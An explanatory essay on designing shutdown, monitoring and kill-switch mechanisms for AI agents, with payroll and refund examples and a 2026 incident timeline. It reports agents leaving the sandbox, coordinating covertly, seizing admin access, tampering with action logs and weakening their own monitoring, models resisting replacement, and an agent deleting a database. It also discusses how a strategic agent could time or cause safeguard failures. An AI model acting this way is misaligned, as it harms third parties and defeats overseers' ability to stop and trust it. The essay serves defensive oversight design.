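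A halt ends all three runs, cancels their credentials and removes any scheduled restart. It leaves 400 people paid and 600 unpaid, an unknown number of payslips in inboxes, an unfinished tax return, and the logs. Nobody can continue the job from where it stopped, so the clerk has to draw up a new list. She should work from the bank's statement, because the agent's record may be a payment behind.

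The effect of a rollback depends on what she rolls back. Restoring an earlier model version is the right choice if a model update caused the mistake with the rates, but it moves no money. Restoring the agent's state from the start of the job is dangerous, because the agent would then pay the first 400 people again, at a cost of another £800,000. To undo the payments' effects, she has to compensate for them. If the old rates were £100 too low, she sends 400 top-up payments totalling £40,000 and corrects the payslips. If the agent had instead overpaid each person by £100, she would have to recover the £40,000 from all 400. If the rates turn out to have been right, the best repair is to pay the other 600 people.

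Now suppose she stops the agent by cutting the power. The bank may have made payment 401 before the harness could record it, in which case a restarted agent would make it again. Khan found that LangGraph, one of the five frameworks, preserved completed work across a planned interruption but repeated some of it after an abrupt kill. Another framework, CrewAI, repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. Developers can guard against this by giving each payment a unique reference, so the bank refuses duplicates. That doesn't help the 600 employees whose rent is due, and other jobs are worse to interrupt than payroll. An agent stopped halfway through converting a hospital's patient records might leave them unreadable to both the old and new software.

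### What the design has to provide

The clerk needed a safe stopping point, a moment when no payment is half done. In payroll, this falls after the harness has recorded one confirmation and before the agent instructs the next payment. The harness should determine the stopping point, since otherwise the agent decides when the stop takes effect. Waiting for that point can cost more than stopping at once. Suppose an abrupt stop leaves one payment in doubt, which takes £40 of the clerk's time to trace, while waiting risks one more wrong payment of £2,000 that she may never recover. Waiting is cheaper only if that payment has less than a 2% chance of being wrong, and someone who has just pressed stop usually suspects a higher chance than that. Stopping points should therefore be frequent, and the harness should stop the agent at a set deadline even if it has not reached one.

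She also needed an inventory of every copy, delegated task, scheduled job and credential. The harness has to record each item when it is created, because nobody has time to search for them in an emergency. Casper and Mindermann give a similar list for retiring an agent safely: revoking its credentials, terminating its sub-agents and background tasks, releasing its computing resources and preserving the audit evidence. They leave the study of retirement to future work, but an unplanned halt requires all of these steps at short notice.

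The design needs either a delay or an approval before an irreversible act. A delay keeps the act reversible for a while. In April 2026 an AI coding agent working for the startup PocketOS deleted the company's database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that one call, with no confirmation, also deleted the backups because they were on the same storage volume as the live data. The hosting company, Railway, eventually recovered the data and, according to Tom's Hardware, extended its policy of holding deletions for 48 hours. A payroll system could similarly hold each batch of payments for an hour before the bank sends it.

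Approval is harder to get right. Waghmare and Sufi suggest basing approval requirements on how far people can undo an action. An agent could make restorable changes freely and report them afterwards, ask first or stay within an agreed budget where compensation is possible, and never take an irreversible action without approval. If the last rule applied to each of 1,000 payments, the clerk would spend all morning approving them one by one. Casper and Mindermann note that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have named this approval fatigue as a central weakness. It would be better to show her the whole list once, with the total and the rates beside last month's.

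Rolling back also requires a tested earlier version. Old weights may not work with tools, databases or a harness that have changed since, and the older model may have the same fault. A company can find these problems only by rehearsing the rollback, which means loading the old version, running a dummy payroll through it and timing the switch.

### The Singapore and Berkeley guidance

Most of this agrees with the principle of interruptibility in the Singapore Consensus. Casper and Mindermann also want developers to offer graduated steps, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination. They cite Google Cloud's idea of "agent undo stacks", which bundle actions so that an operator can reverse them as one unit. For the payroll agent, such a stack would hold 400 payments that nobody can reverse, so it would have to store compensating actions instead. The guidance on agents acknowledges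 a larger limit. It addresses agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that work as engineered and effectively pursue the wrong goal. Protecting the stop mechanism from such an agent requires further measures.

In February 2026, Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley published a risk-management profile for AI agents, which PPC Land (2026) describes as a 67-page set of standards. It recommends human checkpoints when an agent has worked unsupervised for too long or made too many calls, automatic shutdown when thresholds are breached, and manual shutdown as a last resort. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) also cites its recommendation to identify actions that would compensate for an agent's mistaken interactions with the outside world. A checkpoint after every 100 payments would have paused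 the payroll agent after it had sent £200,000, rather than £800,000.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework of its kind, but argues that its controls assume agents take discrete, reviewable actions. In practice, an agent plans, calls tools and delegates within a single cycle, so it has already made the decisions that matter by the time a threshold triggers a checkpoint. The article also criticizes the profile for treating shutdown as the ending of a single entity, since stopping a parent agent does not stop the agents it has delegated work to.

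The payslips show that the point about delegated tasks is right, but the point about discrete actions is only half right. Even if an agent plans fluidly, it acts through separate requests, and the harness can hold any of them. The article's own remedy, human approval before specified actions above a risk threshold, depends on this. Its real advantage over the profile's checkpoints is that the approval comes before the action.

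A check that evaluates each request separately can miss harm that comes from a sequence of requests. Reading a salary file and visiting a website are each harmless alone, but an agent that does both may be leaking the salaries. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs under different approval rules. A rule that only distinguished reading from writing caught 18 of 29 attack actions. A guard that also considered what the agent had read earlier in the session caught all 29 and required only nine more approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 additional catches came from treating web visits as a possible way to send data out, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of sequence. Either rule also required many approvals, about 1,900 across the harmless runs.

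### Keeping the weights

After a halt, the developer still has to decide what to do with the model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of those it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, though not to act on them. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the promise as going beyond anything at other AI companies, but wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models.

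If the weights are kept after a halt, a false alarm loses the company some days of work, not the model itself. If a halt led to deletion, managers would hesitate until the evidence was overwhelming. Investigators also need the weights to rerun a model from different points in an incident, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

Anthropic also justifies storing model weights by noting that some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. If an agent values running in future at V and believes the company will run it again with probability q, it expects to lose (1 − q)V from a shutdown instead of V. This reduces its reason to resist only if it knows about the promise to store its weights, believes it and cares about running at all. An agent whose goal is to finish the payroll by Friday gains nothing from having its weights stored. Google DeepMind's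 Gemini result is consistent with this, since telling the model that it would be wiped did not make it resist. Anthropic also found that Claude objected most to being replaced by a model that didn't share its values, which storing a copy does not prevent.

The drawback of preserving a model's weights is that a dangerous model continues to exist. A thief could copy it, or a later management could decide to run it again. Anthropic's promise makes no exception for a model that proves dangerous, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* expresses the hope of making past models publicly available again. But a company can preserve weights without keeping them ready for use. It could encrypt a dangerous model, store it offline and divide the key among several people, so that nobody could reload it alone or by accident. Deletion would be safer still if the company could show that no other copy remained,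 but that is difficult for a model that has run in several data centres for months.

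## What makes oversight preventive: warning signs, decisions and response time

The earlier a pause or halt comes, the more harm it can prevent. In the online shop, the payment firm could prevent the doubled refunds by refusing any refund larger than the original charge. Without that limit, the engineer could still interrupt the agent after twenty wrong refunds, before the loss becomes serious. If she finds out only at the end of the month, she can only ask customers for the money back.

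Prevention and interruption both count as preventive oversight because they take effect before serious harm, while a response after the harm is reactive. Most monitoring of agents aims at interruption. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitors as a way to stop an agent before it can cause harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that a monitor does this by triggering automated safeguards or a human review. A monitor may catch everything that happens over a weekend, but it is still reactive if its alarms only go to a log that nobody reads until Monday.

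### The response-time condition

Interruption works only if the overseer is faster than the damage:

detection + decision + execution < time to serious damage.

Response time starts at the first dangerous act and is the sum of the time taken by detection, decision and execution. Detection ends when an alarm reaches a person or program able to act on it, decision ends with the order to stop, and execution ends when someone has confirmed the stop.

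Suppose the shop's agent overpays each customer by £40 and sends one refund a second, and the damage becomes serious once the loss reaches £10,000. That takes 250 refunds, so the engineer has 250 seconds to stop it. A monitor raises the alarm after 60 seconds, and halting every run takes 30 seconds. If the engineer decides in two minutes, the response time is 210 seconds and she is in time. If she is at lunch and takes half an hour to decide, the response time is 1,890 seconds and the shop loses £75,600.

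She could also slow the damage by limiting the agent to one refund every ten seconds. The loss would then take 2,500 seconds to reach £10,000. But if the monitor needs 60 refunds to detect the pattern, detection takes 600 seconds instead of 60. The response time rises to 2,430 seconds, so she stops the agent only 70 seconds before the loss reaches £10,000.

Some harms happen too quickly to interrupt. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so with a single call, so only prevention could have worked. Where interruption is possible, the condition has to hold at the worst times as well as on average, since an agent can go wrong at three in the morning on a public holiday.

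The overseer gains time if she can act on a warning sign that comes before the first dangerous act, such as an agent searching for passwords its task doesn't require. But early signs usually have innocent explanations too. For example, an agent may look for a password because somebody forgot to give it one.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline in UTC. The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation and were mostly trying to find out how it was scored.

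The first signs came in May, during training runs. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving each other notes on a shared internal service. In late May, a team at the company saw an agent using this message board, as well as some internet access that the agents were not supposed to have. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote that OpenAI's employees did not know about the board, but the technical report published eight days later shows that some had seen it.

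On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity evaluation and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Responders intervened only after the agents' heavy use brought down the service that hosted the board late on 4 July. The next day they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

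Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents had joined it within a few hours and roughly 700 were attacking Hugging Face by the afternoon of 11 July. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

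Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 on 19 July, another security alert went off, this time because agents were breaking into OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. They did not connect the agents to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July.

| From | To | Interval | What failed |
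|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see the message board, about 26 May | Intrusion begins, 11 July | About 46 days | Decision: the sighting led to no effective action |
| Security alert, 27 June | Intrusion begins, 11 July | 14 days | Decision: staff advised that stopping was not required |
| Evaluations resume, 7 July | Intrusion begins, 11 July | 4 days | Decision: the restart came before anyone responsible understood the earlier activity |
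| First leak of Hugging Face's internal data, 04:38 on 11 July | Security alert, 12:03 on 19 July | 8 days 7 hours | Detection: OpenAI did not notice the intrusion |
| Security alert, 12:03 on 19 July | Runs begin to stop, 17:37 on 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes | Decision and execution |

About 8 days and 13 hours passed between the first leak and the first stopped run, and detection took up 97% of that time. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but they did not run on these evaluations, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". The attack on Hugging Face had already died down by the time of the alert, so for Hugging Face, OpenAI's oversight was entirely reactive. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity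 to many runs having ended and to the attack having produced little that helped the agents fool the scorer.

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. That fits the week after 11 July but not the weeks before it, when OpenAI's staff had seen the message board twice and a better detector would have added little to what they could already have known. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or what the agents' messages meant, so the information had stopped at a lower level of the company.

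The June advice may have looked reasonable at the time, because a test of hacking ability tends to set off security alarms when it is going well. The on-call staff therefore had an innocent explanation for the alarms. OpenAI now says some of the early signs should have triggered an earlier response.

Agents also did damage during the five and a half hours on 19 July. Within two hours and forty minutes of the alert, they had used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, and two hours after that they created an administrator account for themselves. Carrying out the shutdown took longer still. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used this family of models, but it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alert. The company is now building a tool that can find and halt evaluations by type of agent or task, to address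 the inventory problem from the payroll example on a much larger scale.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a new procedure on 18 August. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

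On 27 June the evaluation kept running because nobody had established that it needed to stop. The new rule stops a run unless someone has established that it is safe to continue, so unclear cases, which include most early warnings, now lead to a pause. The rule also limits decision time. Staff no longer have to be confident that something is wrong before they act, and nobody has to defend a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, because the procedure called for it.

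On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets, provided that the system had rated the alert as severe. On 11 July, it would have left ample time to stop the agents from moving from one machine to several groups of machines. But it would have been too slow for the first theft. Hugging Face's internal data leaked at 04:38, and working credentials were on the message board by 05:04, 26 minutes later. The rule allows up to an hour between detection and the pause, in addition to the time the monitor takes to detect the problem.

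The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a false alarm. The activity on 27 June was real, and responders had correctly identified its source. The rule would have forced a pause if "false" means that the reported activity did not happen, but if it means that the activity is not dangerous, the same staff could have reached the same conclusion within the half hour and let the run continue. OpenAI is working on a list of behaviours that must be escalated, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which would leave less to the judgement of on-call staff.

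OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were openly discussing their plans from 8 July, and a day is far longer than the rule needs. But OpenAI also says that, while reviewing past runs, it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A monitor tuned to one incident will do well on that incident but may do worse on one that nobody has studied. The claim also doesn't include how many harmless runs the same monitor would have flagged that week.

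monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test claims of this kind. The first claim on their list is coverage, meaning that monitors run wherever the company uses agents internally. In July that claim would have failed before anyone needed to ask how good the monitors were.

### What false alarms cost

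A rule that pauses whenever there is doubt depends on how often doubt arises. Take a company with a million agent runs a day, of which ten are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it produces

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms and

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

The monitor correctly clears 99.9% of harmless runs, but fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms are true because harmless runs are so much more common than harmful ones. If each false alarm pauses a run for 30 minutes, the company loses 500 agent-hours a day.

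That averages only 1.8 seconds per run over a million runs, or about 56 agent-hours for each dangerous run caught. This is a small loss if a dangerous run can do anything like what happened at Hugging Face. Staffing is the greater burden. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, 1,009 alarms take 168 hours, which is a day's work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. They would see about 111 false alarms for every true one, and after a few weeks they would probably start to dismiss alarms without looking closely. If the company employed fewer people, more alarms would reach the deadline unchecked and turn into pauses.

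Staged triggers reduce both problems. A trigger is the observation or threshold that sets off an intervention, and in a staged system a weak sign sets off only a mild intervention. Suppose the monitor's alarm only holds the agent's next request for a minute while a slower, more thorough program examines the whole run. Suppose also that this program confirms 95% of the dangerous runs that reach it and clears 98% of the harmless ones. The system pauses the run and pages a person only if the program confirms the alarm.

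| | Single trigger | Two stages | Two stages, more sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs caught, out of 10 | 9 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| Alarms that reach a person | 1,009 | 29 | 209 |
| False alarms among them | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Agent-hours lost | 500 | 27 | 267 |

With two stages, people see 29 alarms a day instead of 1,009, and about three in ten of those are true. However, the second program sometimes clears a dangerous run. The last column shows how the company can make up for this with a more sensitive first-stage monitor, which catches 99% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. This is practical because a false alarm at the first stage now takes up only a minute. This setup catches more dangerous runs than the single trigger did and still loses only about half as many agent-hours.

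The calculation assumes that a dangerous run that gets past one program is no more likely than usual to get past the other. If both programs read the same misleading text, it might fool them both. The first stage also holds the request, which matters because the extra minute would lengthen the response time if the agent kept working while the second program checked it.

OpenAI says its monitoring system works in stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces. They pass suspicious cases to progressively more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers.

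### Human and automatic decisions

With an automatic stop, the response time no longer includes waiting for a person to decide. The stop works as fast at night as during the day, and it isn't delayed by staff choosing to watch for longer. OpenAI is gradually moving in this direction. It is building a system that ends an evaluation if paged staff do not respond within a short time, and its stated end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

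OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that monitoring programs would check the reasoning and actions of Astra-class models and automatically stop activity that might be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. When software calls the model directly, there may be no user to ask, so the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Asking the user is quick, but the user wants the task finished and may know less about the danger than the monitor's designers did.

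There are good reasons to keep people involved. A company that hires an agent to test its defences wants it to behave like an intruder, and a person can call the company to check. A program could make the same mistake everywhere at once, so one bad update to a monitor could stop thousands of agents mid-task. Someone who learned what triggers a shutdown could deliberately stop a competitor's agents. In 1980, human cross-checking exposed the false alarm about Soviet missiles.

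The missile case is an argument against automating drastic, irreversible responses. Pausing an agent is usually neither drastic nor irreversible, as long as it stops at a safe point and keeps its state. It therefore makes sense to let a program pause the agent and let a person decide whether to resume it or shut it down permanently. The pause gives staff time to find out what happened. If suddenly stopping an agent would be dangerous, as with one that controls a hospital's equipment, it needs a different arrangement, such as an automatic switch to a simpler system.

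People can still get the restart wrong. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken over one of its services, and the agents were on the internet again within a day or so. The UK's AISI took longer to resume after agents in one of its own tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and committed to tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and a review of its test design before running them again. AISI reported the incident in August and was ready to resume most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

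Another problem is that an automatic stop that rarely fires looks the same from the outside as a broken one. OpenAI hopes that future models will be aligned well enough never to trigger its automatic stop. If so, the company will have to test the stop to learn whether it works, and it plans to add automated probes that regularly check whether its controls still function.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

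Chain-of-thought monitoring can give overseers more time to respond because an agent often writes down its plan before acting. A monitor that reads the plan can raise the alarm before the first dangerous act, whereas one that sees only actions has to wait for it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), this is because training rewards a model for its final answer and does not directly supervise the reasoning behind it. The reasoning may therefore contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Wijk and colleagues found that even the agents that tampered with the records of their actions in the Hugging Face incident showed little interest in altering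 their chains of thought.

This advantage depends on how developers train their models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it a fragile capability in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). The forum advises developers, other things being equal, not to train models to make their reasoning look nice, because a model rewarded for presentable reasoning may keep misbehaving but stop writing about it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that the company had designed its training to make this less likely.

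Honest reasoning can mislead a monitor too. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. The Anthropic monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident had much the same weakness.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor agents across AISI's tests of new models. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, notes among other results that models can now solve much harder problems without writing down any working. If a model can plan a harmful act without writing the plan down, the overseer gets no early warning and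 can detect nothing until the model acts. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

An overseer who relies only on monitoring agents' reasoning may therefore lose that source of warning. The alerts OpenAI received on 27 June and 19 July came from ordinary security tools that monitored the agents' network activity and use of credentials. The June network alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, while OpenAI estimates that its improved reasoning monitor would have given more than a day's warning.

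## What a shutdown mechanism needs when the agent can anticipate it

An early warning does little good if the stop that follows it doesn't work. Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades. Their emergency stop, called a safety instrumented system, uses a sensor, a small dedicated computer and a valve or switch to halt the process when, for example, the pressure in a tank gets too high. The plant's ordinary controls regulate the pressure, and the safety system acts only when they fail. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a CSET analysis, cites these systems as an established form of the kill switch that lawmakers now want for AI.

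The safety system needs its own sensor. If it shared one with the ordinary controls and that sensor stuck at a low reading, the controls would keep raising the pressure and the safety system would detect nothing wrong. IEC's *Functional safety* (2003), international guidance for the process industries, covers the independence of control functions from whatever starts an accident. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* counts a layer of protection as independent only if someone can demonstrate that it could not fail from the same cause as any other layer.

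Engineers rate such a system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when the plant needs it. Because the system is normally idle, it can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a valve jams once in 50 years on average and the plant tests it every year. A jam then lasts about six months before a test reveals it, so the valve is jammed about 1% of the time and fails about once in 100 demands. With monthly tests it would fail about once in 1,200.

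A second valve should help a great deal. If each fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. But the same dirty fluid might clog both, or the same technician might fit both wrongly. Write p for each valve's probability of failure and β for the share of failures that have a common cause. A simplified formula for the probability that both fail is

((1 − β)p)² + βp.

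With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.009² + 0.001 = 0.001081, or roughly once in 925. The second valve makes the plant about nine times safer instead of a hundred times. The fuller formulas in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) also separate an independent part from a shared one. Here the shared part is over 90% of the total, so a third valve with the same weakness would improve the figure only to about once in 1,000, whereas keeping two valves and halving β would improve it to about once in 1,700.

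A β of one tenth is only an assumption here. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) bases its β values for each type of equipment on operating experience from the petroleum industry, but nobody has a comparable record for stopping AI agents.

### When the hazard can choose its moment

The calculation assumes that a dangerous moment and a broken safeguard coincide only by chance. This holds for a pressure tank, because a jammed safety valve does not cause the pressure to rise.

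A strategic agent could wait for the safeguard to break. If two stops are both out of order one ten-thousandth of the time, neither works for about 53 minutes a year. If they are both out of order 1/925 of the time, that rises to nine and a half hours. An overheating tank would go unstopped only if it happened to overheat during those hours, but an agent that could tell when both stops were down might wait until then to act. The risk would then depend mostly on whether the agent could detect the failure, and average downtime would no longer measure it.

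An agent might also cause the failure. Let q be the probability that the agent has disabled something both stops depend on by the time the overseer needs them. The probability that both fail is then q + (1 − q) × 0.001081. If q is 1%, both fail about once in 90 demands, slightly more often than a single stop did at the start. If q is 10%, both fail about once in 10. Adding more stops that depend on the same thing doesn't reduce q.

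*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), makes the same point about people. A shutdown may fail because the developer won't act, because it can't, because the agent has compromised the developer's own systems, or because people can't agree in time that a shutdown is justified. A capable agent could cause any of these failures by deceiving or coercing people, or by feeding them false monitoring data. All four happening together would be "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange" rather than bad luck.

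The agents of 2026 mostly fell short of this. Those that attacked Hugging Face dealt with each security check as it got in their way. But q doesn't depend on motive. The two OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring in October disabled a safeguard, whether they meant to evade oversight or only misread their instructions.

### Keeping the stop out of reach

First, the agent must not be able to alter, delay or disable the stop. To check this, a designer can list everything the stop depends on, such as the program that carries it out, the account that program runs under, the network connection and the phone that wakes the person on duty, and then check whether the agent's credentials give it access to any of them. If the online shop's stop button runs on the same computer and under the same user account as the agent, the agent could break it while tidying up files. The designer should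 also account for access the agent might gain later, since OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a service they were only supposed to use.

Least privilege, the rule that each agent gets only the access its task requires, shortens that list and limits the damage if every shutdown mechanism fails. It also keeps a strategic agent from reading information that could help it anticipate a shutdown. An agent that writes refund letters, for example, does not need to read the monitor's settings or the staff rota.

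A shutdown mechanism shouldn't depend on secrecy. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. The same assumption suits shutdown mechanisms because manuals and incident reports can end up in a model's training text. Even if an agent knows that a payment firm can cancel its access key, that knowledge doesn't let it restore the key.

An instruction to accept shutdown fails this first requirement because it works only through the agent's own choices. Even if an agent obeys the instruction in 999 of 1,000 ordinary tests, the formula shouldn't count it as a stop that fails once in 1,000 demands. Overseers mostly need the stop when something has already gone wrong with the agent, and the same problem may make it ignore the instruction. The instruction may have dropped out of the agent's record, a hijacker may have replaced it, or the agent may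 have persuaded itself not to follow it. If agents have stopped following instructions in 40% of dangerous runs, the instruction will fail in at least 40% of those runs, however good the test results were. The instruction is still worth giving, since an agent that cooperates can stop tidily, but it doesn't count as a mechanism, and the other stops have to be good enough without it.

### Permissions that run out

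On a train with air brakes, air pressure holds the brakes off. If a hose bursts, the pressure drops and the train stops. This is a fail-safe default, a design in which the system stops when a signal, permission or component is lost. A machine that needs a signal to stop will keep running if the wire is cut.

The equivalent for an agent is a permission that expires unless an overseer renews it. The shop's agent was overpaying £40 a second, and its engineer had 250 seconds before the loss reached £10,000. Suppose the payment firm issues keys that last four minutes. If a monitor catches the error in time to withhold the next renewal, the agent can send at most 240 wrong refunds, worth £9,600, even if no stop command arrives.

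Expiry also changes what an agent could gain by interfering. Blocking the overseer's messages keeps an agent running if it stops only on command, but ends the run if the agent needs her to renew an expiring key. The agent then has a reason to seek renewals, so it must also not be able to influence the decision to renew, as it could if the renewal service simply asked it whether all was well.

Agents that need their permissions renewed to keep running will sometimes stop for no good reason. If the renewal service is down for an hour each month, every agent that depends on it loses that hour. Shorter permissions further limit the damage from a bad agent but make the system more sensitive to small faults. Work that is dangerous to interrupt still needs a simpler system to take over when the agent stops.

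### Layers, confirmation and drills

Layers are independent only if they belong to different people and run on different systems. The engineer can stop the harness, the payment firm can cancel the key and the bank can refuse payments above a limit. These layers have separate log-ins, staff and records, so getting past one would help an agent little in getting past the others. Two monitors built on the same model are less independent, and two stops that rely on the same employee offer little more protection than one while that employee is asleep.

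Each layer also needs confirmation from outside the agent that its stop took effect. Without it, an overseer may believe that everything has stopped when it hasn't, as OpenAI did in July. If confirmation doesn't arrive by a deadline, the next layer should act without waiting for a meeting. For example, the harness might get ten seconds to stop the shop's agent before the payment firm cancels the key. If requests keep arriving half a minute later, the hosting company cuts the connection.

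Drills find faults that develop unseen, just as tests find jammed valves. They also reveal simpler problems, such as an outdated phone number. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, has a separate category for "test independent failures", which routine testing doesn't uncover. Evaluation awareness adds to this category, because an agent that recognises a drill may stop when asked but behave differently in a real emergency. It is therefore better to run drills on a stand-in program that ignores every request to stop. If the layers can halt that program, the result doesn't depend on an agent's cooperation. Some drills should be unannounced and held at night, because the mechanism also depends on the staff.

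### Guarding the switch

Anyone who can shut down an agent can misuse that power. An intruder could shut down a hospital's scheduling agents and demand a ransom, or a strategic agent could shut down the monitor that watches it. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article on a bill before Congress, argues that compulsory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages, which critics thought attackers could also exploit. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also warns of a security risk.

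The objection is strong against a single switch that stops many companies' systems at once, but much weaker against cancelling one agent's payment key, which the payment firm can already do and quickly undo. So the more a stop affects, the more protection it should have. One person, or a program, should be able to pause one agent, but withdrawing a model from every customer should require more than one person's agreement.

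But requiring agreement makes a legitimate stop less reliable. Suppose each authorised person is unreachable 5% of the time, and an attacker who tries to trick one of them into a wrongful stop succeeds 1% of the time. If these chances are independent, the options compare as follows:

| Who has to order the stop | A needed stop fails | A wrongful stop succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 5% | 1% |
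| Either of two people | 0.25% | 2% |
| Both of two people | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three people | 0.7% | 0.03% |

Requiring two out of three people to agree to a shutdown is the best compromise, and safety engineers use the same arrangement for sensors. It loses much of its advantage if all three people read the same dashboard, because one falsified screen could mislead them all. Each person should be able to check a separate source.

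### Where a stop can act

The overseer also has to decide where to intervene. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says there is "no single plug to pull". Feldgoise and colleagues describe several levels at which a stop can act. Each has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. On the network it might block one address or cut the connections among many, and in a data centre it might disconnect one chip or the whole building. Colgan and colleagues arrange similar measures as a ladder and give the reasons each might fail. The table below combines the two approaches and adds chips as a separate level.

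| Level | Who can act | What else may stop | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | Developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | From one customer's runs to every customer's | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Credentials | Developer, cloud provider, or whoever issued the key | Other programs that use the same key | The agent holds keys or accounts that nobody knows about |
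| Network | Internet carriers, exchanges, the data centre's operator | From one address to a whole site's traffic | One missed connection is enough |
| Data centre | Its operator | Every customer's work in the building | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Chips | Whoever runs the machines, or the issuer of a chip licence if such a scheme existed | Every job on those chips | Nobody knows which chips to stop |
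| Electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Everything on the site, perhaps its neighbours too | Backup power, or a copy in another country |

The right level of intervention depends on the incident. For someone misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the person's address or account. An agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing may need several broader measures at once, from companies that have never worked together. To give a useful order, responders need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. Contact details, such as a carrier's telephone number, should be collected before an emergency.

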